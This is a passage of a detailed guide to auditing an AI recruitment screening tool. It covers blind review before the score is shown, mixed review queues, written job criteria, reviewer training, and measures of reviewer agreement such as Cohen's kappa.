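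Professionals show the same effect. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms mixed into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% when half of the mammograms they read showed cancer.

People miss more cases when the answer is nearly always "no", partly because they stop looking sooner and require stronger evidence before they answer "yes". Some misses may also be slips. In a 2007 experiment, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, though later work with more realistic images found that many misses remained. Letting reviewers reopen a recent verdict is still an easy precaution.

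These experiments used images, and the effect on reading CVs may be smaller, particularly if reviewers have to answer a question about every criterion and so can't stop early. But wrongful rejections are rare enough for the effect to matter. In the earlier example with 900 flagged and 8,100 unflagged rejections, 15% of the flagged ones and 1.67% of the unflagged ones are wrongful, so each group contains 135 errors. If reviewers miss 10% of the errors in flagged files and 30% of those in unflagged files, the employer will, on average, estimate 216 wrongful rejections instead of 270. It will also estimate that its triggers catch 56% of errors, when they catch 50%.

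If reviewers missed 20% in both groups, the estimated total would again be 216, but the estimate for the triggers would be correct. Giving flagged and unflagged files equal attention therefore helps even when reviewers make mistakes.

Reviewers may also miss errors in a sample that appears to have none. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 400 random files suggests that at most about 68 of the 9,000 rejections are wrongful. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, that limit rises to about 96. To make this correction, an employer needs to know what share of errors its reviewers miss. It can measure this with seeded cases, which are files whose correct verdict it already knows.

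### Blind review before disclosure

In a blind review, the reviewer judges the application before seeing the tool's score. The reviewer reads the original application, records whether it meets each written criterion and gives an overall verdict. The software locks these answers and then displays the score, the outcome and any explanation. The reviewer can then give a different final verdict, with a reason, and the software stores both verdicts.

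If every file in the queue is a rejection, the reviewer knows what the tool decided even when the score is hidden, so the employer should mix in some of the 1,000 advanced applicants. Adding 100 of them at random to the 400 rejected files would take about 20 more hours. If 80% of advanced applicants meet the criteria, as assumed earlier, 92 of the 500 files would contain a suitable applicant on average, or 18%, compared with 3% of the rejected files alone. The employer would also learn more about wrongful advancements. A strong advanced applicant may make the next, borderline one look weak, so reviewers should compare each file with the criteria and not with the previous file.

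The most direct evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the tool's output comes from outside recruitment. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore won't necessarily make final decisions more accurate, because some reviewers will stick to their own mistakes. This matters less in quality review, where the employer wants an independent verdict to compare with the tool's.

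The blind verdict also helps the employer detect deference to the tool. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that expert testimony is currently the only workable way to prove automation bias, in part because people can disagree about the correct outcome in areas such as hiring. With two verdicts on each file, an employer can at least see who changed their mind and when. Suppose reviewers judge that 20 rejected applicants should have advanced, but switch to the tool's verdict on eight of them after seeing its output. If reviewers explain five of those changes by citing a fact they had overlooked, such as a missing licence, the tool's output was useful. If they give no such reason for the other three, a second reviewer should read those files without seeing the score or the first reviewer's verdicts.

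The employer should calculate the error rate from the blind verdict unless a reviewer or second reader can identify a specific fact that shows it was wrong. It should set this rule in advance, because managers who dislike the result might otherwise choose whichever verdict gives the lower rate.

Blind review removes the tool's influence but leaves the reviewer's own preferences. The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues still favoured some applicants by gender and nationality when they had no tool. The employer can hide names, photos and other personal details that the criteria don't require. Jobindex does this, but women there were still less likely than men to be contacted.

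Some faults are visible only in the output, such as a score of 11 out of 10 or a transcript that doesn't match the recording. The reviewer can still judge the original application first and examine the fault afterwards. Where a manager has to consider every applicant, the software could hide the score until the manager has answered the questions about essential criteria. This would make it harder to rubber-stamp a rejection, though a manager could still click through the questions.

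### One queue for random and flagged files

A label such as "flagged: low confidence" suggests that the tool is probably wrong, while "random check" suggests that it is probably right. Under Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer who knows that only 1.67% of unflagged rejections are wrongful has little reason to read them closely. The employer should therefore mix random and flagged files in one randomly ordered queue, use the same form for both, and hide from reviewers why each file was selected.

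Mixing flagged and unflagged files also makes wrongful rejections less rare in the queue. With 95 flagged and 305 unflagged files, about 19 of the 400 rejections are wrongful, or 4.8%. With 250 flagged and 150 unflagged files, the share is 10%. Participants in Wolfe and colleagues' study still missed 16% of the tools they were searching for when 10% of the images contained one, so a mixed queue should reduce missed errors but not eliminate them. The recruitment experiments described here did not test mixed queues or hidden labels, so the case for both rests on the image studies and on how readily people respond to other hints.

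Reviewers who don't know why a file was drawn may miss something, because some triggers identify what needs checking. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the software flagged a nursing qualification from another country may not look up whether it is equivalent. The employer can partly solve this by asking about equivalent qualifications on the review form for every file. It can also show the reviewer the trigger and the tool's output after the blind verdict, and let them look at the file again.

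Reviewers must not be able to tell from anything else in a file why it was selected. If only interviews flagged for poor audio come with a recording, reviewers will soon work out what a recording means, so every interview in the queue should have one. The employer needs the probability of selection for its estimates, but should keep it in a record that reviewers can't see. Files with an applicant's complaint are an exception, because the reviewer has to read what the applicant wrote. The employer can handle these files separately, or withhold the complaint until the reviewer has given a blind verdict.

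### Limits on volume

Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers do better when they have more time. Among the candidates on Jobindex's list, the ratio of women to men was 0.65 for those whose entry a recruiter saw, 0.74 for those whose details the recruiter opened, and 0.79 for those the recruiter contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny produced more equal choices. They also note that recruiters were told to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which may explain why the ratios varied from month to month. But they didn't measure the time spent on each candidate, so other differences between the stages could have caused the ratio to rise.

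No experiment described here shows how many files a reviewer can safely read in a day. At 12 minutes per file, a limit of 25 files a day would mean five hours of reading for each reviewer, and two reviewers would finish 400 files in eight working days. That limit is a reasonable starting point, provided managers don't set a target that rewards finishing early.

If the queue is in random order, the employer can test its limit on session length. Reviewers should find wrongful rejections about equally often in the first and second halves of their daily sessions. If they find 15 in the first halves and four in the second, with the same number of files in each, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. Tiredness is then a likely explanation, and the employer should shorten the sessions and have someone reread the later files.

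Minimum reading times are a less reliable check. A reviewer can leave a file open while answering emails, and may need only a minute to confirm that an applicant lacks a required licence. Very short times are a reason to reread some of a reviewer's files, but they don't prove carelessness.

### Reasons for agreement as well as disagreement

Many systems let a reviewer confirm the tool's result with one click but require a written explanation to override it. Because disagreeing takes more work, a tired or hurried reviewer will tend to agree. The employer also has no evidence of what the reviewer considered before confirming a result, and reviewers confirm nearly all results.

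The form should therefore require the same kind of reason for every verdict. For a rejection, the reviewer names the criterion that the applicant failed and the part of the application that shows it, or notes where the evidence should have been. The reason should be specific enough for another reviewer to check, such as "Requires two years of payroll experience, and the CV shows eight months" rather than "Not strong enough". If this takes one extra minute per file, 400 reviews will take less than seven extra hours.

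Reviewers should record their reasons before they see the tool's output. Some participants followed the recommendations but called them unimportant, which shows that people may not know what influenced a choice. A reason written after seeing the score may therefore only justify the verdict it suggested. The recruitment experiments did not test whether written reasons make reviewers more accurate. The more certain benefit of written reasons is that an employer can see when two reviewers have rejected the same applicant for different reasons or read the same criterion differently.

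## A written standard and training in applying it

When two reviewers read the same criterion differently, the employer should first check whether the criterion has one clear meaning. "Good payroll experience" could mean six months or six years, and training won't make reviewers agree until someone decides which. The employer needs a written standard for each job before it trains anyone.

### Criteria from the job

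The criteria should come from a job analysis, a study of what people in the role do and what they need in order to do it. Suppose one vacancy in the invented campaign is for a payroll officer. An analyst interviews two current payroll officers and their manager, lists the officers' tasks over a month, and asks which mistakes cause the most trouble. The officers run the monthly payroll, calculate tax deductions, check the totals in a spreadsheet and explain errors to staff.

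Each criterion must relate to one of these tasks. A degree requirement would fail that test, much as the high-school requirement did in *Griggs*. The analyst should also leave out anything a new employee can learn in the first few weeks, such as how to use the company's own payroll software.

Next, the analyst writes down what counts as evidence for each criterion:

| Criterion | Met | Unclear | Not met |
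|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of payroll work | Payroll jobs in any country that add up to at least 24 months | Payroll was one of several duties, and the CV doesn't show how large a part | Under 24 months, or only entering hours for others to process |
| UK tax deductions | An example of calculating deductions or correcting tax codes, or a qualification that covers them | "Knowledge of PAYE" with no example | No evidence |
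| Spreadsheets | An example of checking totals with formulas | "Excel" in a list of skills | No evidence |
| Explaining pay | A written answer that gives the cause of a pay error and the date of the correction | Only one of these | Neither |

An applicant who meets all four criteria advances, and one who fails any of them does not. If some are unclear and the rest are met, the reviewer asks the applicant about the unclear ones before deciding. The job analysis can't prove that 24 months is the right minimum, but once the employer has chosen it, reviewers can apply it consistently.

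Two people should independently apply the draft to about ten old applications. If they disagree because of the wording, the analyst rewrites it. The standard must also be short enough to use. For *A field study of the impacts of workplace diversity*, which involved real job applications, researchers and HR professionals designed a scoring guide that an evaluator could complete in less than ten minutes.

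### A completed review form

Applicant 4127 applied for the payroll job and the tool rejected the application. The CV has two columns. It lists 14 months of payroll work at a hotel, a two-year career gap, and 13 months at a care company. The reviewer's form looks like this:

| Part of the form | Rule | Entry for applicant 4127 |
|---|---|---|
| Information to use | CV, written answers and documents from the applicant | CV and both answers |
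| Information to ignore | Name, photo, age, address, nationality, career gaps, prestige of past employers, anything found online | Career gap |
| Payroll work | Rating and evidence | Met: 14 months at hotel plus 13 at care company |
| UK tax deductions | Rating and evidence | Met: corrected tax codes at care company |
| Spreadsheets | Rating and evidence | Met: checked monthly totals with formulas |
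| Explaining pay | Rating and evidence | Met: second answer gives cause and payment date |
| First verdict | Before seeing the tool's output | Advance |
| Tool's output | Visible after the first verdict | 4.1 out of 10, rejected, "13 months of payroll experience" |
| Likely error | File misread, criterion misapplied, cut-off misapplied, output missing, or cause unknown | File misread: hotel job, in second column, is missing |
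| Final verdict | Reason for any change | Advance |
| Whom to tell | Quality lead, on the same day, if other files may have the same fault | Told quality lead about two-column CVs |
| Record | Reviewer, date, time taken, versions of the tool and the standard | Filled in by the software |

The reviewer should override the tool whenever the criteria and the evidence lead to a different result, and doesn't need a manager's permission to do so. The hiring manager can waive a criterion, for example when an applicant has only 20 months of payroll work but seems excellent. The employer logs these exceptions separately from corrections.

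One person, the quality lead, should be responsible for handling the errors that reviewers report. For an isolated error, the lead puts the applicant back into the process and logs the cause. If the cause could affect other people, the lead searches for similar files that day and tells the provider. If the fault may affect many applicants or disadvantage a protected group, the lead holds all unsent rejections from that stage. The lead needs the power to hold them without the agreement of the manager who wants the vacancy filled. Each log entry stays open until someone has recorded what the provider did and whether the correction worked.

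Reviewers will also meet cases that the standard doesn't cover, such as unpaid payroll work for a charity. The quality lead should decide whether such work counts, add the ruling to a shared list, and check whether it changes any earlier verdicts. *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of medical students' reflective writing, used a shared document of this kind so that all five raters applied the same clarifications.

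### Frame-of-reference training

Some reviewers will apply even a clear standard inconsistently. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* reports that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some of the dog handlers who used it, and suggests that they might benefit from discussion and examples. Frame-of-reference training provides both. Raters practise on sample files and compare their ratings with reference ratings agreed by experts.

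For the payroll job, the training would go as follows:

1. The trainer explains each criterion and contrasts neighbouring levels, such as "Met" and "Unclear".
2. Reviewers sort short extracts by criterion and level. "Entered staff hours for the payroll team", for example, belongs under payroll work and is "Not met".
3. Each reviewer rates a complete application alone, without seeing the tool's score or the reference rating.
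4. The trainer displays everyone's ratings beside the reference rating and explains the reasons for it.
5. The group discusses the differences. A reviewer who subtracted the career gap from applicant 4127's experience would learn here that only months in payroll jobs count.
6. Reviewers repeat the exercise with new applications.

*Trade-Offs Between Assessor Team Size and Assessor Expertise in Affecting Rating Accuracy* (Wirz, Melchers and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar sequence for people who assessed candidates for a sales manager's job. Reviewers should commit to a rating before they see the experts' verdict. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which medical examiners engaged less with a sample performance when they already knew the expert panel's score.

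### Who makes the reference ratings

A payroll officer, a payroll manager and a recruiter could make the reference ratings for the payroll job. Each rates the files alone, without seeing the tool's score, and notes the evidence. They then meet, settle their differences and write a reason for each agreed rating. If they can't agree on a file, the standard probably needs rewriting, and the file shouldn't be used in a test.

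The panel should include people from different positions, because colleagues may share the same habits. In one study in *Dedicated Poster Abstracts*, two senior doctors and two trainee doctors scored all 103 applications for a medical training post. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.93 among raters at the same level but only 0.58 between the levels. The senior doctors gave an average score of 7.6 out of 10, and the trainees gave 6.6. A panel drawn from only one group would have agreed easily and then trained everyone else to score as strictly or leniently as it did.

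Any reviewer should be able to dispute a reference rating by naming the criterion and the evidence. Someone who did not rate that file then decides the dispute and gives written reasons. If the rating changes, the employer corrects the test results of everyone who rated the file. The provider can submit evidence but shouldn't have a vote, because the employer will use these ratings to judge the provider's product. Written reasons also help persuade reviewers to accept a rating. Thampy and colleagues report that some examiners dismissed the experts' score when they found the justification unconvincing.

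### What the meta-analyses found

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate. Woehr and Huffcutt published the first, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, in 1994. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated it with more than four times as many studies. Both express the benefit as d, the difference between the average accuracy of trained and untrained raters, divided by the standard deviation of individual raters' accuracy.

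Two meta-analyses found that training made raters more accurate, with an effect size (d) of 0.83 in the first and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. The second estimate is safer to rely on because it draws on far more studies.

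In this research, "accuracy" usually means closeness to experts' ratings. Frame-of-reference training teaches people how the experts think, and the studies then test whether they rate as the experts do, so some improvement is unsurprising. The improvement doesn't show that the experts were right about who would do the job well. This limitation matters less for quality review, where the employer wants every reviewer to apply the employer's standard.

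The size of the benefit also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found the largest gains on a measure of how well raters distinguish between people on each criterion. A reviewer who rated every applicant one level too low could do well on this measure, because the applicants would still be in the right order, but reject many who should advance. The employer should therefore check whether each reviewer tends to rate too high or too low, as well as how many mistakes they make.

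Older training mostly warned raters about common errors, such as leniency and the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the ratings for everything else. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training reduced the halo effect but did not improve accuracy. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, cites earlier research in which such training made ratings less accurate. Accuracy can fall because some ratings that look like errors are correct. If an applicant really is strong on all four payroll criteria, a reviewer who has learned to distrust uniformly high ratings may wrongly lower one of them.

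Another method trains people to observe carefully and take notes. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report a d of 0.77 for its effect on rating accuracy in the 1994 meta-analysis, though this method has been studied much less. In their own experiments with 85 students and 42 employees, people who learned about rating errors knew more about biases than the others did. Those who took a course combining all the methods came closest to the experts' ratings of an employee's tasks. The student groups had only 15 to 19 people each, so this is modest evidence for a combined course. An employer could still reasonably add a few minutes on note-taking and common errors to frame-of-reference training.

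Practice seems to matter more than explanation. In *Rater training*, an experiment published in 2017, repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. The training content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict, so the employer should spend most of the training time on practice files with feedback.

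### Evidence closer to recruitment

Most of this research concerns ratings of people's work performance. The study by Wirz and colleagues is closer to recruitment. In it, 225 psychology students and 158 managers, all first-time assessors, rated videos of candidates for a sales manager's job after frame-of-reference training, observation training or neither. The researchers then combined individual ratings to simulate teams of one to ten assessors. Training affected accuracy more than team size or whether the assessors were managers or students. Larger teams made up for a lack of training only when the assessors were students. An employer therefore can't rely on a second untrained manager to correct the first.

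Baret's *How Does Frame-of-Reference Training Increase Rater Accuracy?* (2018) reports a smaller experiment in which 32 students rated three videotaped job interviews. Those who received frame-of-reference training were more accurate.

Research funding offers evidence on training people to score written files. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler, McKnight and colleagues randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch an 11-minute training video or no video. The video explained each point on the nine-point scale used by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research funder, and gave viewers examples to score. The professors then matched four short descriptions of proposals to scores on the scale. Those who had seen the video chose the right score 74% of the time and had a reliability of 0.89, compared with 35% and 0.61 for the others.

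The professors did not read any proposals, and the descriptions came word for word from the NIH's scoring guide, so the experiment tested whether people knew the scale. Sattler and colleagues call their results a probable best case. The experiment also gives employers a reason to train experienced recruiters, because reviewers who had served on an average of 19 panels thought they knew the scale better than novices did but were no more accurate.

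In *A field study of the impacts of workplace diversity*, two evaluators with HR experience trained by scoring 20 practice job applications and fell short of the target reliability of 0.60. They discussed their differences, scored ten more and reached 0.68. This shows that such training is practical, but not that the discussion caused the improvement, because there was no untrained comparison group and ten applications are too few.

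The strongest reason for caution about training comes from medical schools. Thampy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of training for examiners who watch students perform clinical tasks and found mixed results. The largest trial involved 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. One group spent 35 minutes watching two sample performances, seeing the expert scores and discussing them, while a control group did not. The training did not improve accuracy overall, but it improved accuracy on borderline performances and reduced the variation among examiners whose scores were unusually high or low.

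In several of the other studies, training made examiners stricter. In one, 21 doctors scored videos of 242 students, and those who had taken a 90-minute workshop gave lower marks but were no more accurate. In the invented campaign, reviewers who became too strict would find fewer wrongful rejections, which would make the tool look better than it was. Many of the practice files should therefore be borderline applications that meet the criteria.

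None of these studies trained people to check a recruitment tool's outputs. Practice with feedback would probably help there too, since the reviewer's first task is to rate an application. The size of the benefit is unknown.

### Unconscious-bias training

Training about unconscious bias can change what people say about bias without changing their decisions. In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues reported testing nine short exercises on 6,321 people. All nine immediately reduced racial preferences as measured by an implicit association test, but none of the effects lasted more than a few hours or days. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 492 studies, Patrick Forscher and colleagues found little evidence that changing people's results on such measures changes their behaviour.

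Workplace evidence is also mixed. In a study published in 2019, Edward Chang and colleagues tested a short online course on gender bias with 3,016 employees of a global company. The course changed attitudes but not behaviour among groups that had been less supportive of women, and it changed some behaviour among groups that already strongly supported women. These studies did not measure how accurately people review job applications. The slight effect of taking an association test before screening CVs, described earlier, was only a trend.

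A short session can explain why the form lists information to ignore, but the employer shouldn't count the session as protection against bias. Hiding the applicant's name and requiring evidence for each rating are more direct safeguards because they change what the reviewer sees and has to write.

### What reviewers need to know about the tool

Training about AI also needs to include practice. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with help from software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the software make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

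Facts about the tool won't make reviewers independent of it either, as Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment with a discriminatory tool showed. Reviewers still need the facts to explain an error and to know when to report it. For the payroll vacancy, they could fit on one page:

- **Inputs:** The tool uses the text of the CV and the two written answers. It does not use attached certificates.
- **Known faults:** It loses text from some two-column CVs and doesn't recognise some foreign payroll qualifications.
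- **Meaning of the score:** A score of 7 out of 10 describes how closely the application matches the job description. It does not mean a 70% chance of doing the job well, and reviewers can't compare it with scores from other vacancies or versions of the tool.

The provider should supply this information and update it with each new version. Reviewers who are given a list of known faults may look for those and miss others, so the practice files should include some errors that are not on the list. Reviewers should rate these files before seeing the tool's output, as in a blind review, and then try to explain any differences.

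### A training plan

The times below assume 12 minutes per application, plus discussion:

| Stage | Time per reviewer | Practice material | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and definitions | 1 hour | 12 short extracts | Evidence for the method, judgement for the time |
| First practice round | 3 hours | 10 applications | Evidence for practice with feedback, judgement for the number |
| Second practice round | 3 hours | 10 new applications | As above |
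| The tool | 1.5 hours | 4 applications with the tool's outputs, some of them wrong | Limited evidence from other fields |
| Test | 4 hours | 20 new applications, pass mark of 18 | Judgement |
| Refresher before each campaign and every three months | 1.5 hours | 5 new applications | Judgement |

The first five stages take 12.5 hours per reviewer, or 25 hours for two. If three experts each rate the 44 complete applications, that adds 26 hours, not including discussion. The total of 51 hours is about two-thirds of the 78 hours that the 400 reviews require. The employer can reuse the files while the job and its criteria stay the same, so this work will take much less time in later campaigns.

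Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of training and its benefits. In one small study, examiners who had two and a half hours of training improved no more than those who had 30 minutes or none. Another study found that training did not help people who were already accurate. An employer with little time could therefore start with the test and give the practice rounds only to reviewers who fail it. Those reviewers would then need a new set of test files.

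Other studies used a similar number of practice files. The two evaluators of job applications used 30, and the raters of medical students' writing used 22 before their reliability reached 0.80. Researchers have set pass marks in different ways. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, raters had to match an expert panel's verdicts on sample videos exactly for one kind of rating and come within one point for another. These studies don't show that 18 out of 20 is the right pass mark for reviewing job applications.

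The pass mark separates good reviewers from mediocre ones reasonably well. Someone who gives the right verdict 95% of the time has a 92% chance of scoring at least 18, while someone who is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance. If the weaker reviewer can take a second test, the chance of passing at least once rises to 37%. Anyone who fails should therefore practise more before trying again, and someone who fails twice should not review applications for that job.

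The test should contain a chosen mix of applicants, such as eight who should advance, eight who should not and four whose applications need a follow-up question. A reviewer who rejected everyone would score 8 out of 20. If the test were a random selection of rejected files with a wrongful rejection rate of 3%, the same reviewer would be right 97% of the time on average.

The refresher dates have the least evidence. None of the 20 studies in Thampy and colleagues' review examined refresher training. Two found that benefits were still present after a month, while the study that tested at two months found none. The three-month interval is therefore a guess, and the employer should shorten it if reviewers' accuracy falls sooner. Reviewers also need new training as soon as the criteria change, and a new fact sheet whenever the tool changes.

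### Whether a strict standard suppresses expert judgement

A payroll manager with 20 years of experience may recognise ability that the standard misses. For example, an applicant may have spent three years working out wages, overtime and deductions for a building firm but describe the job as "site administration". A reviewer who follows the standard too literally could mark the payroll criterion "Unclear" or "Not met", while the manager would recognise that the applicant can do the work.

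*Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees, recognises that assessors' individual habits can be useful when they rest on good evidence. It gives the example of an expert in patient-centred interviewing who pays close attention to those skills. But such an expert may neglect other parts of the consultation. *Guidelines* recommends training and shared standards but accepts that they will not remove all variation between assessors. Thampy and colleagues say it is unresolved whether training should make examiners give the same scores or help them share their reasoning.

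The employer can add the payroll manager's knowledge to the standard as a rule, such as "Calculating wages and deductions counts, whatever the job title." This would help every applicant who has done that work, including those whose files go to another reviewer. If only the manager applies the rule, an applicant's result depends on who opens the file. Li and colleagues' hiring data also give reason to doubt experts' general impressions.

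Reviewers should still be able to record disagreement with the standard. The form can include an optional comment, separate from the verdict, in which a reviewer explains why the criteria give the wrong result for an applicant. If several reviewers make the same point, the employer should reconsider the criterion. Otherwise, well-trained reviewers could consistently apply a bad one. If the employer changes a criterion during a campaign, it has to apply the new version to all applicants, including those it has already rejected, and draw a fresh random sample.

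## Measuring whether reviewers agree and stay accurate

A reviewer who passes the 20-file test may still apply a criterion more strictly three months later, and if only one person reads each file, nobody will notice. Some files should therefore go to two reviewers who work independently. When their verdicts differ, either one of them has made a mistake or the written standard is unclear.

### Which files to read twice

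In the invented campaign, the review queue holds 400 rejected files with 100 advanced ones mixed in. Software can pick a random fifth of the queue for a second reading, which takes about 20 extra hours. It should draw these files separately from the flagged, unflagged and advanced ones so that every group is included. Both reviewers judge each file without knowing that anyone else is reading it.

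A second reviewer should also check every wrongful rejection that the first reports. These checks remove false alarms, but they don't belong in the agreement figures because they cover only files the first reviewer reported as wrongly rejected. For the same reason, they can't find wrongful rejections that the first reviewer missed, whereas random second readings can.

### Ways to measure agreement

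| Measure | When to use it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any verdicts | Share of files with the same verdict, including matches due to chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers, unordered categories or yes/no | Agreement beyond chance |
| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers, ordered grades | The same, with large disagreements counting for more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Many reviewers, even if each reads only some files | 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance |
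| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications |

All except percentage agreement equal 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of files on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each reviewer gave each verdict as many times as before but assigned the verdicts to files at random.

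Weighted kappa suits ordered ratings such as "Met", "Unclear" and "Not met". The common quadratic weights count each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so "Met" against "Not met" counts four times as much as "Met" against "Unclear". Suppose two pairs of reviewers each rate 100 files, and every reviewer gives 40 "Met", 20 "Unclear" and 40 "Not met". Each pair disagrees on 20 files, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.69. If one pair disagrees only between neighbouring levels and the other only between "Met" and "Not met", their weighted kappas are 0.88 and 0.50.

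Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement on categories, ordered grades and scores. Researchers with more than two reviewers also use Fleiss' kappa, which normally needs the same number of verdicts on every file.

If differences between applications give scores a variance of 3 and differences between reviewers add a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. The "absolute agreement" version of this correlation includes any constant gap between reviewers, which another version ignores. An employer with a cut-off score needs absolute agreement, because a reviewer who scores everyone a point lower will reject more people.

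### Why 90% agreement can give a kappa of 0.44

Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 rejected files, drawn from a queue with many flagged ones:

| | Reviewer B finds an error | Reviewer B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A finds an error | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reviewer A finds none | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

If two reviewers check the same 200 files and agree on 180, their agreement is 90%. If each finds an error in 10% of files, by chance both would find one in 1% of files and neither would in 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had found errors in half of the files and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

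The same thing happened in a study of dogs' eyes. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half passed but kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

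Some statisticians think kappa is unfairly low in such cases. Two experts may both reject most applicants because most don't meet the criteria, but kappa discounts this agreement as chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that the calculation of chance agreement unrealistically assumes that reviewers are always guessing.

A low kappa can still reveal a problem that 90% agreement hides. If the two reviewers had each found 10 errors but none in common, they would have agreed on 90% of files, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The employer should therefore also report agreement on errors, which is twice the number of errors both reviewers found, divided by the sum of the two reviewers' error counts. In the table this is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. The same calculation for files without errors gives 94%, so these reviewers agree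 much less on the files that matter most, those with errors.

Kappas from queues with different error rates are not comparable. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes how kappa depends on both how common each outcome is and how accurate the reviewers are. For example, suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of wrongful rejections and correctly leave 98% of the other files alone, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa would be about 0.43 if 3% of the files were wrongful rejections and 0.63 if half were.

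This is one reason to distrust fixed cut-offs for "good" agreement. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and they differ between scales. Their score of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on two others. An employer can sensibly compare its reviewers' kappa with last quarter's figure for a similar mix of files, but it shouldn't adopt 0.6 or 0.8 as a pass mark just because a textbook does.

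Kappa is also very uncertain in small samples. With 200 files, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.24 to 0.65. With 40 files in the same proportions, it runs from about zero to 0.90, so agreement could be no better than chance or almost perfect. If only 3% of all files are wrongful rejections, a sample of 40 has a 30% chance of containing none. If both reviewers then find no errors, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. This also happened to two pairs of reviewers in *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, because each pair had agreed to exclude every article in its small batch.

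A more even mix of applicants who do and don't meet the criteria helps more than a slightly larger sample. If half of the 40 applicants meet the criteria and the reviewers agree on 90%, kappa is 0.80, with an interval of about 0.61 to 0.99. The employer can get such a mix by having two reviewers read advanced files as well as rejected ones. Some advanced files will be easy to judge, so the employer should still look separately at disagreements over rejected files.

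### How far recruiters and interviewers agree

People who screen CVs without a shared standard often disagree. Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, describe a study in which 76 technical recruiters each judged about 30 engineers' CVs. Nearly 500 CVs went to more than one recruiter, and two recruiters judging the same CV agreed on whether to interview the candidate 64% of the time. Because recruiters recommended 62% of candidates, they would agree about 53% of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.24. Two recruiters' estimates of the same candidate's chance of passing a technical interview differed by 41 percentage points on average.

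Lerner's company, interviewing.io, sells interview practice and has an interest in showing that CVs are a poor guide, but it ran the study with outside academics. In an earlier, informal experiment that also included engineers and hiring managers, Lerner found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13. A study by Kickresume, which sells CV-writing tools, found somewhat better agreement. Six recruiters each judged the same 100 CVs matched with job advertisements, and the kappas between any two recruiters ranged from 0.34 to 0.66, averaging 0.49.

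Agreement seems to improve when reviewers have detailed written rules. In *Competence-Level Prediction and Resume & Job Description Matching Using Context-Aware Transformer Models*, Li, Fisher and colleagues (2020) used real applications for clinical research coordinator jobs at Emory University. Two recruiting experts first sorted 50 CVs into four job levels or "not qualified" without guidelines, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.16. They then wrote rules, tried them on another 50 CVs with a third person who was not an expert, and revised them. After five rounds, kappa was 0.61.

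The revisions defined "clinical experience", set years of experience for each kind of degree, added a category for doctors trained abroad, and excluded student research jobs of 1,000 hours or less. The study can't separate the effect of the rules from that of practice, and each round used different CVs. Agreement also remained uneven. In the last round it was 0.67 for "not qualified" but only 0.34 for the second job level. An employer should therefore calculate agreement for each criterion as well as for the overall verdict.

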